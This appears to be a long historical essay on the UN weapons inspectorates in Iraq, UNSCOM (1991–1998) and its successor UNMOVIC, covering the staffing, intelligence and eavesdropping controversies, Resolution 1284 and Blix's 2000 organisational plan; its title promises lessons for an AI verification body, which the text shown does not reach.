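# UNMOVIC, the second United Nations weapons inspectorate for Iraq, 1999–2008, and what its history suggests for an AI verification body

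## The first UN inspectorate in Iraq and why it lost its standing, 1991–1998

The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) was a weapons inspectorate that the UN Security Council created in December 1999 and abolished in June 2007. Its task was to find out whether Iraq still had, or was rebuilding, the chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles that the Council had forbidden it in 1991. Its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months, from November 2002 until just before the US-led invasion of March 2003. UNMOVIC replaced the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which did the same work from 1991 to 1998. UNSCOM disposed of many weapons but lost the trust of several governments on the Council while doing so. Much of UNMOVIC's design can be understood only as a response to complaints about UNSCOM.

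### The ceasefire terms

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out early in 1991. On 3 April, the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless", under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, and the plants and laboratories used to develop and produce them. It also had to give up any attempt to acquire nuclear weapons. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without that state's consent.

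The resolution also tied the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, to disarmament. The ban would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step, and any of the five permanent members could block that agreement. The inspectors' findings therefore directly affected Iraq's income, and partial compliance did not ease the ban. Hatt (2001), a British defence official who had served as an UNSCOM commissioner for about three years, thought this was a mistake. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, he wrote that he would have preferred to lift sanctions in stages, each tied to a specific Iraqi action.

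The Council gave the nuclear work to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based organisation that checks civilian nuclear programmes, and set up UNSCOM for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. UNSCOM also chose which undeclared sites the IAEA's inspectors should visit. It was a subsidiary organ of the Council, a body that the Council creates by resolution and can alter or abolish only by a further decision. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, later explained the choice in an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. He thought nobody could have adapted the IAEA's machinery, with its board of governors and general conference of member states, to coercive searches. The Council also wanted to supervise decisions about entering undeclared sites itself, because they touched on Iraq's sovereignty.

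In May 1991 the UN and Iraq exchanged letters that set out the inspectors' rights. The inspectors could go to any site without notice, copy any record, interview people, photograph from the air and take samples out of the country. Besides looking for existing weapons, UNSCOM had to check over the long term that Iraq was not restarting the banned programmes, a task the Council called ongoing monitoring and verification. Much of this concerned dual-use items, which are equipment or materials with both civilian and weapons uses, such as a fermenter that can produce vaccine or anthrax. Iraq rejected the monitoring plan for two years before accepting it in November 1993. UNSCOM then installed cameras and sensors at factories, and from October 1996 both Iraq and the exporting country had to notify the inspectors of dual-use goods bound for Iraq.

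### What UNSCOM found and destroyed

The inspectors' basic tool was the material balance, an account that compares what a state made or imported with what it used, what was destroyed and what inspectors found. Iraq undermined this method in the summer of 1991 by secretly destroying part of its stocks. It admitted this only in March 1992, when the undeclared items turned out to include some 90 missiles and over 24,000 chemical munitions. From then on, UNSCOM had to reconstruct quantities from fragments. For missile engines that Iraq had built itself, UNSCOM compared the estimated weight of the components with the weight of the ingots and scrap that Iraq presented as their remains.

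Even so, UNSCOM achieved considerable results. After the inspections stopped, a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed the evidence for the Council. Amorim (1999), in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, reported that UNSCOM had destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported. It had also supervised or certified the disposal of over 88,000 filled and unfilled chemical munitions, more than 600 tonnes of chemical agents and some 4,000 tonnes of the precursor chemicals used to make them. The chemical balances, however, rested on totals that Iraq had declared and UNSCOM had not fully verified. Iraq also said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, but it could not show what had become of them. Inspectors called a gap like this an unresolved disarmament issue, and it was not in itself proof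 that the shells still existed.

UNSCOM's most striking discovery was Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no such programme, and in August admitted only to "defensive" research. According to the United Nations chronology of the inspections, UNSCOM's evidence led Iraq to admit on 1 July 1995 that the programme was offensive, though it still denied having put any agent into weapons. Five weeks later General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then withdrew its latest declaration, admitted that it had filled weapons, and handed over large quantities of documents that had been hidden on a chicken farm. Iraq's first admission of an offensive programme thus came before the defection, which popular accounts tend to credit with the whole discovery. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam, the main production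 plant, in May and June 1996.

Ekéus has since written that the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that UNSCOM and the IAEA had finished their task by 1997. He was writing about his own years in charge of UNSCOM. At the time, nobody outside Iraq could have been sure that the task was finished. By 1998 the inspectors had seen several "full, final and complete" declarations prove unreliable, and they had good reason to distrust the next one.

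### Staff and money from governments

The Council gave UNSCOM sweeping rights but no regular budget. A proposal to charge all UN members failed for lack of agreement, and the Council decided that Iraq should pay. Iraq refused until 1996 to sell oil on the UN's terms, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. In October 1996 Ekéus warned that UNSCOM would have to begin closing down in January unless oil money arrived. Its cash spending was about $25–30 million a year. In its official profile of UNSCOM, the UN valued governments' help in kind at about twice that amount, so roughly two-thirds of UNSCOM's resources came as aircraft, equipment, premises and people.

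Staffing caused UNSCOM the most trouble. In 1998 its New York office had just over 60 staff. Some 20 held UN contracts, and over 40 were seconded by governments that kept paying their salaries while UNSCOM covered their travel and daily expenses. In its *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history of the weapons and the inspections, UNMOVIC admitted that it was "sometimes difficult to demonstrate objectively" that seconded staff answered only to UNSCOM. UNMOVIC did not accuse them of serving their own governments, but UNSCOM had no good way to prove that they weren't. This mattered because UNSCOM's findings helped decide whether Iraq could sell its oil.

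UNSCOM's defenders pointed out that in 1991 no international body carried out on-site verification of chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, and that most of the people who understood these weapons worked in national ministries and defence laboratories. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who became one of UNSCOM's chief inspectors, said in the American television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (Frontline, 1999) that people who interpret aerial photographs for a living also work for governments. Hatt accepted that intelligence analysts would keep informal links with their old agencies, but concluded that an inspectorate should, where possible, pay the analysts itself.

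Laboratory work raised a similar difficulty. UNSCOM sent its samples to national laboratories, in several cases to only one. It usually kept no reserve sample and it gave none to Iraq. When Iraq disputed a result, as it did several times, the inspectors often had nothing left to retest.

### Intelligence and the eavesdropping reports

UNSCOM had no satellites or agents of its own, so it relied on what states chose to tell it and on a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft that the United States flew on its behalf. UNSCOM also gave information to states, as participants have openly described. Ritter was dissatisfied with the CIA's analysis of the U-2 photographs, so he took them to Israel with Ekéus's permission. Israeli analysts added what they knew about particular buildings. The *Washington Post* reporter Barton Gellman told Frontline that they gained access to American imagery in return. Ritter's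 teams also used CIA equipment to listen to Iraqi radio traffic during surprise inspections and learn how Iraq moved material out of their way. CIA specialists helped plan this work, and Ritter said that Ekéus knew they worked for the CIA.

The case for working with intelligence agencies was that Iraq had left the inspectors no other way. David Kay, who led early nuclear inspections, doubted that he would have found anything without satellite photographs and other intelligence. He also called the arrangement "a bargain with the devil", because the agencies would sooner or later use the access for missions of their own. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekéus in July 1997, pointed out that the units that moved weapons material out of the inspectors' reach also guarded Saddam Hussein. Even if UNSCOM investigated the concealment honestly, it was bound to gather information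 about his security, which was valuable to any government that wanted him gone.

In January 1999 the *Boston Globe* and the *Washington Post* reported a more serious charge, that US agencies had used UNSCOM as cover for eavesdropping. According to Gellman, UNSCOM staff had to drive out to the monitored factories to collect tapes from the cameras, and the United States offered to build radio relays that would send the pictures straight to Baghdad. The technicians who installed the relays were covert operatives, and they built in a hidden antenna that could pick up microwave communications. Nobody told UNSCOM about the antenna or the intercepts, which revealed a good deal about Iraq's military, most of it unrelated to banned weapons. If his account is right, the operation differed in kind from the radio monitoring that UNSCOM's own teams carried out to find weapons.

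The two chairmen responded differently. Ekéus treated the story as true, calling the operation wrong and speaking of "a fatal lack of judgment" by those who had ordered it. Butler told Frontline only that it would have been wrong if it had happened, and in a *Globe* interview he flatly denied that UNSCOM had facilitated spying. According to a *Post* report that the Institute for Public Accuracy reproduced, confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, said he had obtained what he regarded as convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government.

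Ritter, who had resigned by then, went further than anyone, claiming that the United States had taken over the whole intelligence operation and had used his team's findings to choose bombing targets in December 1998. He inferred the targeting from the bombing of two sleeping quarters at a barracks in Tikrit, which he said only his inspectors could have identified. Butler strongly doubted this because the Pentagon had so many other sources, and Kay did not believe that events had happened as Ritter described. The claim about the hidden antennas is better supported, though the public case for it rested on press reports and on how former officials responded.

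Allegations were enough to damage UNSCOM's standing, even before there was proof. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, in *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*, traced the decision to replace UNSCOM to allegations that it had not been impartial and that Western agencies had used it to spy. Hatt thought UNSCOM had on the whole handled secrets responsibly, but still called the allegations "a great destroyer of international confidence".

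### Quarrels over how to inspect

Iraq objected that UNSCOM's methods were intrusive, and some Council members sympathized. Others criticized UNSCOM for being too soft. In June 1996, after Iraq had kept inspection teams out of several sites, Ekéus agreed to special procedures for places that Iraq called "sensitive" on security grounds. The United States and Britain complained that he had made a concession. Although Hatt came from one of those two governments, he could not see what else Ekéus might have done when the powers behind UNSCOM gave no coherent support to a strict reading of its rights. He argued that limited access was better than none.

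Late in 1996 UNSCOM began a systematic investigation of how Iraq hid things, which led it to the security services and the palaces. The Washington Institute's *From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC* (2000), a report of a policy forum, describes growing unease among some permanent members of the Security Council about this tough approach and the risk that it would lead to US military action. Some inspections were confrontational. In September 1997, after inspectors seized papers at a food laboratory that suggested biological work by Saddam's Special Security Organization, Ritter led a convoy of 14 vehicles through Baghdad at night towards its offices, and armed guards stopped it. But Iraq's conduct gave the inspectors reason to persist. That same month, inspectors waiting outside another site filmed people burning documents and dumping ash into a river.

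Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American staff in November 1997, then let them return after Russia intervened. In January 1998 it blocked an inspection team, objecting that too many of its members were American or British. Annan went to Baghdad in February and negotiated separate procedures for eight "presidential" sites. By then the Council had split, with France, Russia and China favouring some easing of sanctions. American commentators tended to attribute this to oil contracts and Iraqi debts. Hatt agreed that commercial motives played a part, but he also cited concern about the effect of sanctions on ordinary Iraqis. He also criticised UNSCOM's last leadership, which he thought sometimes seemed to want to solve all of Iraq's problems and not only the weapons.

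Butler sometimes avoided confrontation. In the summer of 1998 he postponed Ritter's planned raid on the headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath party, and he later said he had refused some of Ritter's operations because they would have failed and harmed UNSCOM politically. Ritter resigned, complaining that neither the Council nor the United States would enforce the resolutions.

### December 1998

Iraq stopped cooperating altogether on 31 October 1998, then promised to let inspections go ahead. In December Butler reported to the Council that Iraq was breaking that promise. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days, in Operation Desert Fox, without Council approval. The bombing began on the eve of a US House of Representatives vote on impeaching President Clinton, which fed suspicion about whose purposes the report had served. Ritter said that Butler had been responding to American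 pressure, but Ritter had left UNSCOM some months before and was speaking as an outsider, though a well-informed one. Iraq's obstruction over the preceding years is also amply documented. Kay answered Ritter's charges as a whole by saying that Iraq, not the United States, had undermined UNSCOM. None of this settles whether Butler's judgement in December was independent, and by then much of the Council was no longer willing to take that on trust.

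Butler withdrew UNSCOM's inspectors from Iraq on 16 December 1998, the day the bombing started. The IAEA's inspectors left the same day, and monitoring stopped.

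## The 1999 review and Resolution 1284

The Security Council spent January 1999 arguing over what should follow the bombing, and on 30 January it took up a Canadian proposal for a review. It set up three panels, on disarmament, the humanitarian situation in Iraq, and missing Kuwaitis and stolen Kuwaiti property, and invited Celso Amorim to chair all three. Many of the ideas behind UNMOVIC came from the disarmament panel. The Council then took almost nine months to agree on a resolution, and three of its five permanent members did not vote for it.

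### What the Amorim panel found

The disarmament panel had twenty members. At the Council's request, they included people from UNSCOM, the IAEA and the UN Secretariat as well as other experts, so some members were reviewing their own work. Among them were Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head, and Jayantha Dhanapala, the UN's under-secretary-general for disarmament affairs. Other members were officials from governments on both sides of the Council's dispute, such as Paul Schulte of Britain and Gennady Gatilov of Russia. The panel met from 23 to 27 February and again from 22 to 27 March. It heard briefings from both inspectorates and considered papers in which Iraq argued its case, but it did not re-examine the evidence weapon by weapon. The report carries weight mainly because such a mixed group adopted a common text.

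Amorim's panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", but what remained unresolved varied a good deal by type of weapon. The IAEA had a coherent account of the nuclear programme, and the few open questions were no obstacle to long-term monitoring. The gaps on missiles and chemical weapons were fairly specific, and included seven missiles that Iraq had built and said it had destroyed, 500 aerial bombs, and the history of its work on the nerve agent VX. The most serious gaps were in the biological programme. UNSCOM had never accepted Iraq's declaration as a full account, and Iraq still had the knowledge and the simple equipment to make biological agents quickly and in volume.

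The panel also noted a possible "point of impasse". Under the existing procedures, further investigation of the old programmes seemed to have yielded less and less in recent years. The Council had tied the end of the export ban to complete disarmament, so if the search had stalled, the sanctions had no foreseeable end and Iraq had little reason to help.

The panel repeated the inspectorates' earlier position on how complete the accounting had to be. No country-wide search can prove the absence of things that are easy to hide, and how much of the remaining uncertainty to accept "is a policy judgement". Inspectors should therefore describe what they know and do not know, and the Council should decide whether that is good enough. Hans Blix, the Swedish former head of the IAEA who became UNMOVIC's first Executive Chairman, held the same view. In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview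 in Arms Control Today, he said a "residue of uncertainty" would always remain in Iraq. He recalled that UNSCOM had tended to treat its own finding on disarmament as decisive for sanctions, whereas he, at the IAEA, had thought the decision belonged to the Council.

### One system in place of two

UNSCOM had kept its search for old weapons separate from its long-term monitoring. It expected Iraq to disclose everything first and inspectors to dispose of whatever was left, after which monitoring could proceed on its own. It therefore did not design the monitoring to look for hidden weapons, and kept it as unintrusive as it could. By 1999 nobody could say when the search would finish, but the monitoring system had been built on the assumption that Iraq's past weapons programmes would already be known.

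Amorim's panel proposed merging disarmament and monitoring, first because inspectors use the same methods for both, from unannounced visits to installed cameras. The IAEA had used much the same procedures for both since its monitoring began in August 1994. The merger also needed no new law, because the monitoring plans that the Council approved in 1991 already gave inspectors full and free access and set out what to do if they found banned items.

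Inspectors should now plan their monitoring on the assumption that Iraq had the expertise to exploit any banned material it might have kept or might later obtain, and no longer assume that they knew what it had done in the past. More rigorous monitoring could then make up for some of the doubt about old stocks. Inspectors would first have to establish a new baseline of what Iraq had acquired and achieved in each field, and then identify the milestones at which they could detect a revived programme. They would visit military sites regularly, need more staff and aircraft, and do more of their laboratory analysis in-house. They would also keep the right to investigate any part of the old programmes. The more questions Iraq cleared up, the less intrusive the monitoring would need to be.

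The panel admitted that settling the priority questions first would give more confidence than monitoring while they remained unresolved. It had been asked only whether the merger was technically feasible, and it said yes, provided inspectors could fully use their rights. During the later negotiations Sergey Lavrov, Russia's ambassador, went somewhat further than the panel's text when he said it had found that conditions now existed for moving the whole disarmament file into monitoring.

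The panel's advice on organisation followed closely from the complaints against UNSCOM. It wanted a "renovated UNSCOM" with "a clear United Nations identity". The UN should employ more of the staff directly and limit its use of people whom governments supplied free. All staff should count as international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. They should come from a broad range of countries and receive training in both inspection and Iraqi sensitivities. A roster of outside specialists could fill temporary posts. Inspectors should keep their public comments factual and leave political evaluation to the Council.

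The panel recommended that the intelligence relationship with governments be "one-way only". States could give information to the inspectors, who would judge it strictly on its credibility and relevance to their task and give nothing back. The panel allowed for some dialogue, since inspectors might need to ask a provider what a report meant. It noted that governments would share more if they trusted the inspectorate to protect their sources. It also saw advantages in the UN being able to draw its own conclusions from satellite and aerial images.

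The panel also relayed suggestions for a collegiate body that could exercise general oversight of the inspectors and hear Iraq's complaints about their conduct. Its members would be technical experts, representatives of Council members and UN officials, and a diplomat from one of the Council's non-permanent members might preside. The Council later adopted a much weaker version of the idea.

The panel's proposals would not get inspectors into Iraq. The reinforced system would be more intrusive than the one Iraq had just shut out, and the panel conceded that nobody could present it as an enticement. The panel called Iraq's acceptance "the fundamental question" and left that question to the Security Council.

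### Bargaining from April to December

In April 1999 Russia proposed a short resolution that would approve the panels' recommendations and ask the Secretary-General to work out practical steps. According to Lavrov, states that wanted to keep using sanctions for their own ends blocked it. Britain and the Netherlands had meanwhile produced their own draft. It had nine co-sponsors by June, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Reestablishing UN Security Council Weapons Inspections in Iraq*. France, China and Russia circulated a rival draft that month.

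The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, compared the British-Dutch and French drafts and found that both would abolish UNSCOM and create a commission with a broadly similar mandate. The commission's chair would report directly to the Council under the British-Dutch draft and to the Secretary-General under the French one.

Sanctions divided the two camps more deeply. The news agency IPS, in *Britain Signals New Crack in Sanctions* (1999), reported that the British text offered Iraq a 120-day suspension if it answered several major questions about its remaining weapons. Clawson (1999), in *Why a New Security Council Resolution about Iraq?*, noted that under the Russian-French proposal sanctions would phase out automatically unless the Council passed a new resolution to stop the process, and Russia, China or France could veto that resolution. If relief instead required a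 fresh Council vote, as in the text finally adopted, the United States or Britain could veto it. The choice of procedure therefore also determined which governments could block a change after the inspectors reported.

Russia and China restated their position in a joint paper on 9 September, and from about then the five permanent members did most of the drafting among themselves. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* records that in November the deadlock also complicated the renewal of oil-for-food, the programme under which Iraq sold oil through a UN-controlled account to pay for food, medicine and other civilian needs.

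Britain made concessions in the last weeks. By Lavrov's account, the sponsors removed a demand for "full cooperation", the phrase central to UNSCOM's December 1998 report, and added that inspectors would judge Iraq by its progress on the remaining tasks. They also removed wording on financial controls that, in Russia's view, would have continued sanctions under another name, and clarified the reference to Chapter VII so that it could not be read as authorising unilateral force. Peter van Walsum, the Dutch ambassador, thought the final text was much closer to the rival proposals than to his own April draft, and said he would not have sponsored it in April.

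### The text and its timetable

On 17 December 1999 the UN Security Council, in *Resolution 1284 (1999)*, created UNMOVIC as a subsidiary organ and gave it UNSCOM's responsibilities. UNMOVIC had to set up the reinforced monitoring system that the panel had proposed, use it to address the unresolved disarmament issues, and identify further sites to monitor. The IAEA kept the nuclear work. Iraq had to give UNMOVIC "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any area, facility, equipment, record or means of transport it wished to inspect, and to any official it wished to interview. UNMOVIC also took over UNSCOM's assets, debts and archives, and replaced it in existing agreements with Iraq. France understood UNMOVIC's duties to include respecting the special procedures for presidential sites that Annan had negotiated in February 1998. Iraq was again liable for the full cost. The Council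 set no expiry date for UNMOVIC's mandate.

The Secretary-General was to appoint experts to a College of Commissioners, which would meet regularly and give the Executive Chairman "professional advice and guidance", including on major policy decisions and his written reports. The panel had suggested giving the College a general power of oversight and a role in hearing Iraq's complaints, but the Council did not adopt either suggestion.

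The rest of the scheme was a sequence of steps, most of which had a time limit but no calendar date.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 December 1999 | The Council adopts the resolution |
| Within 30 days, by 16 January 2000 | The Secretary-General appoints an Executive Chairman with the Council's approval; he also appoints the College |
| Within 45 days of the Chairman's appointment | The Chairman submits an organisational plan for the Council's approval |
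| No date | UNMOVIC and the IAEA both start work in Iraq |
| Within 60 days of that start | Each submits a work programme, including the "key remaining disarmament tasks", for the Council's approval |
| No date | Both report that the reinforced monitoring system is fully operational |
| 120 days after the Council has both reports | If both heads report that Iraq "cooperated in all respects" throughout, the Council intends to suspend civilian sanctions for 120 days |
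| Every 120 days after that | The Council votes on whether to renew the suspension |
| Fifth working day after any report of non-cooperation | The suspension ends, unless the Council decides otherwise |

The Council meant to consider suspending sanctions by December 2000, provided Iraq had met the conditions. Annan appointed Blix in January 2000. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Sign of UNMOVIC Beginning Work as Spotlight Remains on Impact* (2000) reported that he took up the post on 1 March and that Annan named 16 commissioners on 10 March. But every step after the organisational plan depended on Iraq letting inspectors in.

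The Council abolished the ceiling on Iraq's oil sales with immediate effect, though the money still went into the UN-controlled account. This was a humanitarian measure, and van Walsum was relieved that it would apply whether or not Iraq cooperated with inspectors. Lifting the ceiling probably also made the offer of suspended sanctions a little less tempting.

### Where the trigger stayed open

The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* said the procedure was relatively clear, but the Council had left the meaning of terms such as "key remaining disarmament tasks" and "cooperated in all respects" for later discussion. Those terms determined when Iraq would get sanctions relief.

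In paragraph 33 the Council asked for cooperation "in all respects", "in particular in fulfilling the work programmes". In paragraph 34 it told the Executive Chairman to base his assessment on "the progress made in completing the tasks". The text could be read as requiring either fulfilment or progress, and Council members read it both ways on the day of the vote. Alain Dejammet, the French ambassador, argued that progress had to be enough, because suspension would serve no purpose once Iraq had completed the tasks and the Council could lift sanctions outright. His American counterpart, Peter Burleigh, said that the Council could consider suspension if Iraq "fulfils the key remaining tasks". He answered the French point by treating the key tasks as a subset of Iraq's obligations and reserving permanent lifting for the full set. An American fact sheet, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's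 *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999), likewise ruled out any change in sanctions until Iraq had fulfilled the key tasks. Van Walsum added that cooperation was more about performance than attitude.

Both readings have support in the text. The French reading fits paragraph 34 better, and in June 2000 Blix also described the test as "progress" on the key tasks. But he could not yet say whether UNMOVIC's judgement of that progress would be final. The start of the 60-day period was also unclear. Blix argued that work in Iraq could not begin when the first inspector arrived, since his teams would need to establish a new baseline before they could tell the Council what remained to be done.

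The resolution's wording also made sanctions easier to restore than to suspend. In it, the UN Security Council only "expresses its intention" to suspend sanctions, but "decides" that a suspension will end after an adverse report. Suspension and each renewal therefore needed a new vote, whereas sanctions would return automatically. Any permanent member could veto relief even if the inspectors had reported full cooperation. The Council had also postponed a decision on the financial controls that would apply during a suspension. Dejammet complained that the Council was asking Iraq to admit inspectors without knowing what arrangement would follow, and Burleigh promised that the United States would press for rigorous controls.

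### Eleven votes and four abstentions

Eleven members voted in favour: Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Gabon, Gambia, Namibia, the Netherlands, Slovenia and the United States. None voted against. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, for different reasons (UN Security Council, *4084th Meeting*, 1999).

Russia blamed the year's deadlock on the American and British bombing and on what Lavrov called a biased UNSCOM report. He welcomed the late changes but thought the conditions for suspending sanctions were still too easy to exploit. He also objected to continuing unilateral action against Iraq, including the no-fly zones that American and British aircraft patrolled. China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, accused UNSCOM's last leadership of misleading the Council and demanded "absolute control" over its successor. He wanted suspensions to renew automatically while UNMOVIC's reports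 were positive, and thought the sponsors had rushed the vote. France objected mainly to the ambiguity over suspension. It also regretted that the ban on civil flights remained and that pilgrimage travel still depended on a committee in which any member could block a decision. Malaysia wanted a time frame for ending sanctions and had asked the Council, without success, to hear Iraq first.

The three permanent members' objections, then, were more about sanctions and the use of force than about the new inspectorate. Dejammet praised UNMOVIC's design and expected it to be independent of all states. Lavrov approved of the plan for a body that worked collegially and answered to the Council, though he reserved judgement on who would lead it and how. All three members could have vetoed the resolution but chose not to. Six months later, Blix still saw no dissent in the Council from the view that Iraq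 should have no banned weapons and that inspectors should have unrestricted access.

The abstentions still did harm, because the resolution left so much for later. Dejammet noted that the Council would still have to agree, without a veto, on the Chairman, the organisation of UNMOVIC and the list of key tasks. He asked how the Chairman could carry out his mandate if members read the text differently. Namibia, which voted in favour, also doubted whether anyone could carry out a resolution that a divided Council had passed. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said that Iraq had hoped for a veto but appreciated the abstentions. Iraq had rejected the text before the vote, and now had some reason to think that waiting might bring better terms. Lavrov gave Iraq another reason when he warned that Russia had not blocked the resolution but was not obliged to support enforcing it.

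Van Walsum gave the fullest answer for the sponsors. He argued that the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out the Council's decisions and gives a unanimous resolution no more legitimacy than any other. He also rejected the claim that unanimity would have persuaded Iraq, which had shown no sign of accepting anything short of an unconditional end to sanctions. No Council member was willing to grant that. He doubted that all the abstainers would have voted in favour even if the sponsors had met their demands: "Rarely have so many concessions gone so unrewarded." Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, argued that a text designed to win Iraq's consent would have meant abandoning all the earlier resolutions. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British government thought that Iraq would probably reject the package at first but might eventually acquiesce.

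Van Walsum was right about the law, and probably right that a unanimous vote would not have changed Iraq's first response. But he did not answer Dejammet's point about later decisions, for which UNMOVIC would need at least the tolerance of the governments that had abstained. Blix called the resolution "weakened somewhat by the four abstentions" but still binding on Iraq and every Council member. He concluded that UNMOVIC should at least avoid widening the members' differences and, if possible, help narrow them.

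## How UNMOVIC was designed, 2000

The governments that had abstained on Resolution 1284 still had a say in who would run the new inspectorate, and the search took 40 days. Annan considered about 25 people, including Ekéus, who described the search in *Shifting Priorities*, a February 2000 interview in Arms Control Today. He said governments usually compete to get their own nationals into senior UN posts, but this time only one had proposed one of its own. The others, he said, suggested people from other countries because the job looked so difficult that nobody wanted it.

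None of the names won general support, and on 17 January 2000 Annan nominated Ekéus, although Ekéus had asked him not to. The United States, which held the Council's presidency that month, gave members 24 hours to object. According to CBS News, Lavrov sent a formal objection that evening. China and France also opposed the choice. Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Says 'No' to Ekeus* attributed the opposition mainly to a wish for a clean break with UNSCOM, which Ekéus had led, and to the likelihood that Iraq would refuse to work with him. McMahon (2000) reported for the broadcaster RFE/RL that Tariq Aziz had already called Ekéus "old wine in a new bottle". American officials complained that the objectors were letting Iraq veto the appointment.

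France then suggested Blix, who was 71, retired and on holiday in Antarctica. A diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that Blix had been "surprised, reluctant and skeptical" (*U.N. Picks a Chief Iraq Arms Inspector*). The Council never formally rejected Ekéus. Annan (2000), in *Letter dated 26 January 2000 from the Secretary-General*, noted the members' "highest esteem" for Ekéus and their lack of consensus, and recommended Blix instead. The Council approved Blix the next day, 11 days after its own deadline.

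Blix was an international lawyer who became Sweden's foreign minister in 1978 and ran the IAEA from 1981 to 1997. He had overseen nuclear inspections in Iraq but had never belonged to UNSCOM, a combination that suited both camps. Critics could fault his record, because the IAEA's inspectors had visited Iraq regularly before 1991 and missed a large nuclear weapons programme. Edward Luck, a New York University specialist on the UN, told the Los Angeles Times that people in the disarmament field thought the agency had not been bold or intrusive enough.

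### The plan of 6 April

Blix took office on 1 March and had 45 days to design the organisation. *Blix Takes Over UN Weapons Inspectors for Iraq* (Aita, 2000), a US government news report, described his first small team: a former IAEA inspector, a former UNSCOM biologist and an Arabic-speaking Swedish diplomat who had served in Baghdad. Several governments sent people to advise him on the structure. Charles Duelfer, who had run what was left of UNSCOM since Butler's departure in June 1999, resigned, and Blix said an organisation should not have two heads.

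The United Nations published the plan as a *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000) on 6 April. Blix gave the Executive Chairman a small office of advisers, an administrative service and four divisions: Planning and Operations, Analysis and Assessment, Information, and Technical Support and Training. Most of his rules addressed specific complaints about UNSCOM. The table lists the main rules and the weaknesses they left.

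| Fault in UNSCOM | New rule | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments employed and paid most of the experts | UN contracts for most staff, under Article 100 of the Charter | A contract cannot prove where a person's loyalty lies |
| UNSCOM could not do without free experts | Free experts only in special circumstances, with the Chairman's express approval | The Chairman alone decided what counted as special |
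| Expertise mattered more than geographical spread | Recruitment from the broadest possible geographical base | Few countries had people who had worked on these weapons |
| Most inspectors learned on the job | Technical and cultural training before anyone joined the roster | Courses could not replace experience in the field |
| The same people ran inspections and assessed the results | Separate divisions for operations and analysis | Both divisions needed the same few experienced people |
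| Intelligence arrived by many routes, and some went back out | One entry point and a one-way flow | The inspectors' questions and movements could still be revealing |
| Donations and loans covered much of the work | A share of Iraq's oil revenue, and equipment bought through the UN | The income depended on Iraqi oil sales |

Some of these weaknesses were visible in 2000. Others became clear only later, and the inspectors recorded them in *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of UNMOVIC's 2007 Compendium. UNMOVIC presented the chapter as the inspectors' frank view, so it is most useful where they admit that something worked badly.

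### Who employed the inspectors

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments and forbids governments to try to influence them. Blix's plan applied this rule to a staff that the UN would pay. He also created a roster of outside specialists who would complete UNMOVIC's training and then receive a UN contract whenever he called them up. Governments could still suggest candidates, and on 13 March Blix wrote to every member state and to Switzerland, which had not yet joined the UN, asking for help in finding them. But he made the appointments, and many people applied without any government's help.

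UNMOVIC later said that it had used only a few people in Iraq under the exception for government-paid experts, for work such as medicine and communications. These support jobs did not involve choosing which sites to visit or interpreting documents.

Ekéus did not accept that any of this made UNMOVIC more of a UN body than UNSCOM. His own staff, he said, had signed contracts with the same obligations as other UN field staff, and governments had lent them because the Council wanted an efficient operation and no permanent bureaucracy. UNSCOM's experts did have formal duties to the UN, but a seconded official still drew a government salary and expected to return to a government career. According to RFE/RL's *Iraq Report* (2000), Blix told the newspaper *Al-Hayat* that UNSCOM's staff had been under their governments' control "or at least they had the sense of loyalty". UN employment removed the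 most obvious reason for that suspicion. It could not rule out that an inspector was secretly working for someone else as well, and Blix told Arms Control Today that he would throw out anyone he found working for another agency.

Paying its own people also gave UNMOVIC more continuity. According to UNMOVIC, many governments had sent UNSCOM their best experts in the early years and less experienced ones later. UNSCOM often could not get the same inspector back for a follow-up visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites that earlier inspectors already knew. UNMOVIC hoped to avoid this by keeping a permanent core staff in New York and filling out its teams from the roster.

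Recruiting from many countries made it harder to find the necessary expertise. Blix admitted that some regions, especially Africa, had few specialists in these weapons. UNMOVIC later reported a shortage of chemical process engineers, fermenter experts, munitions specialists and missile engineers with the right background. People who had made chemical or biological agents in bulk and put them into weapons came from very few states, the same ones whose influence over UNSCOM had caused trouble. Still, the inspectors thought mixed teams were useful, because colleagues from different countries could temper one another's judgements and Iraq could not plausibly accuse every team of a hidden agenda.

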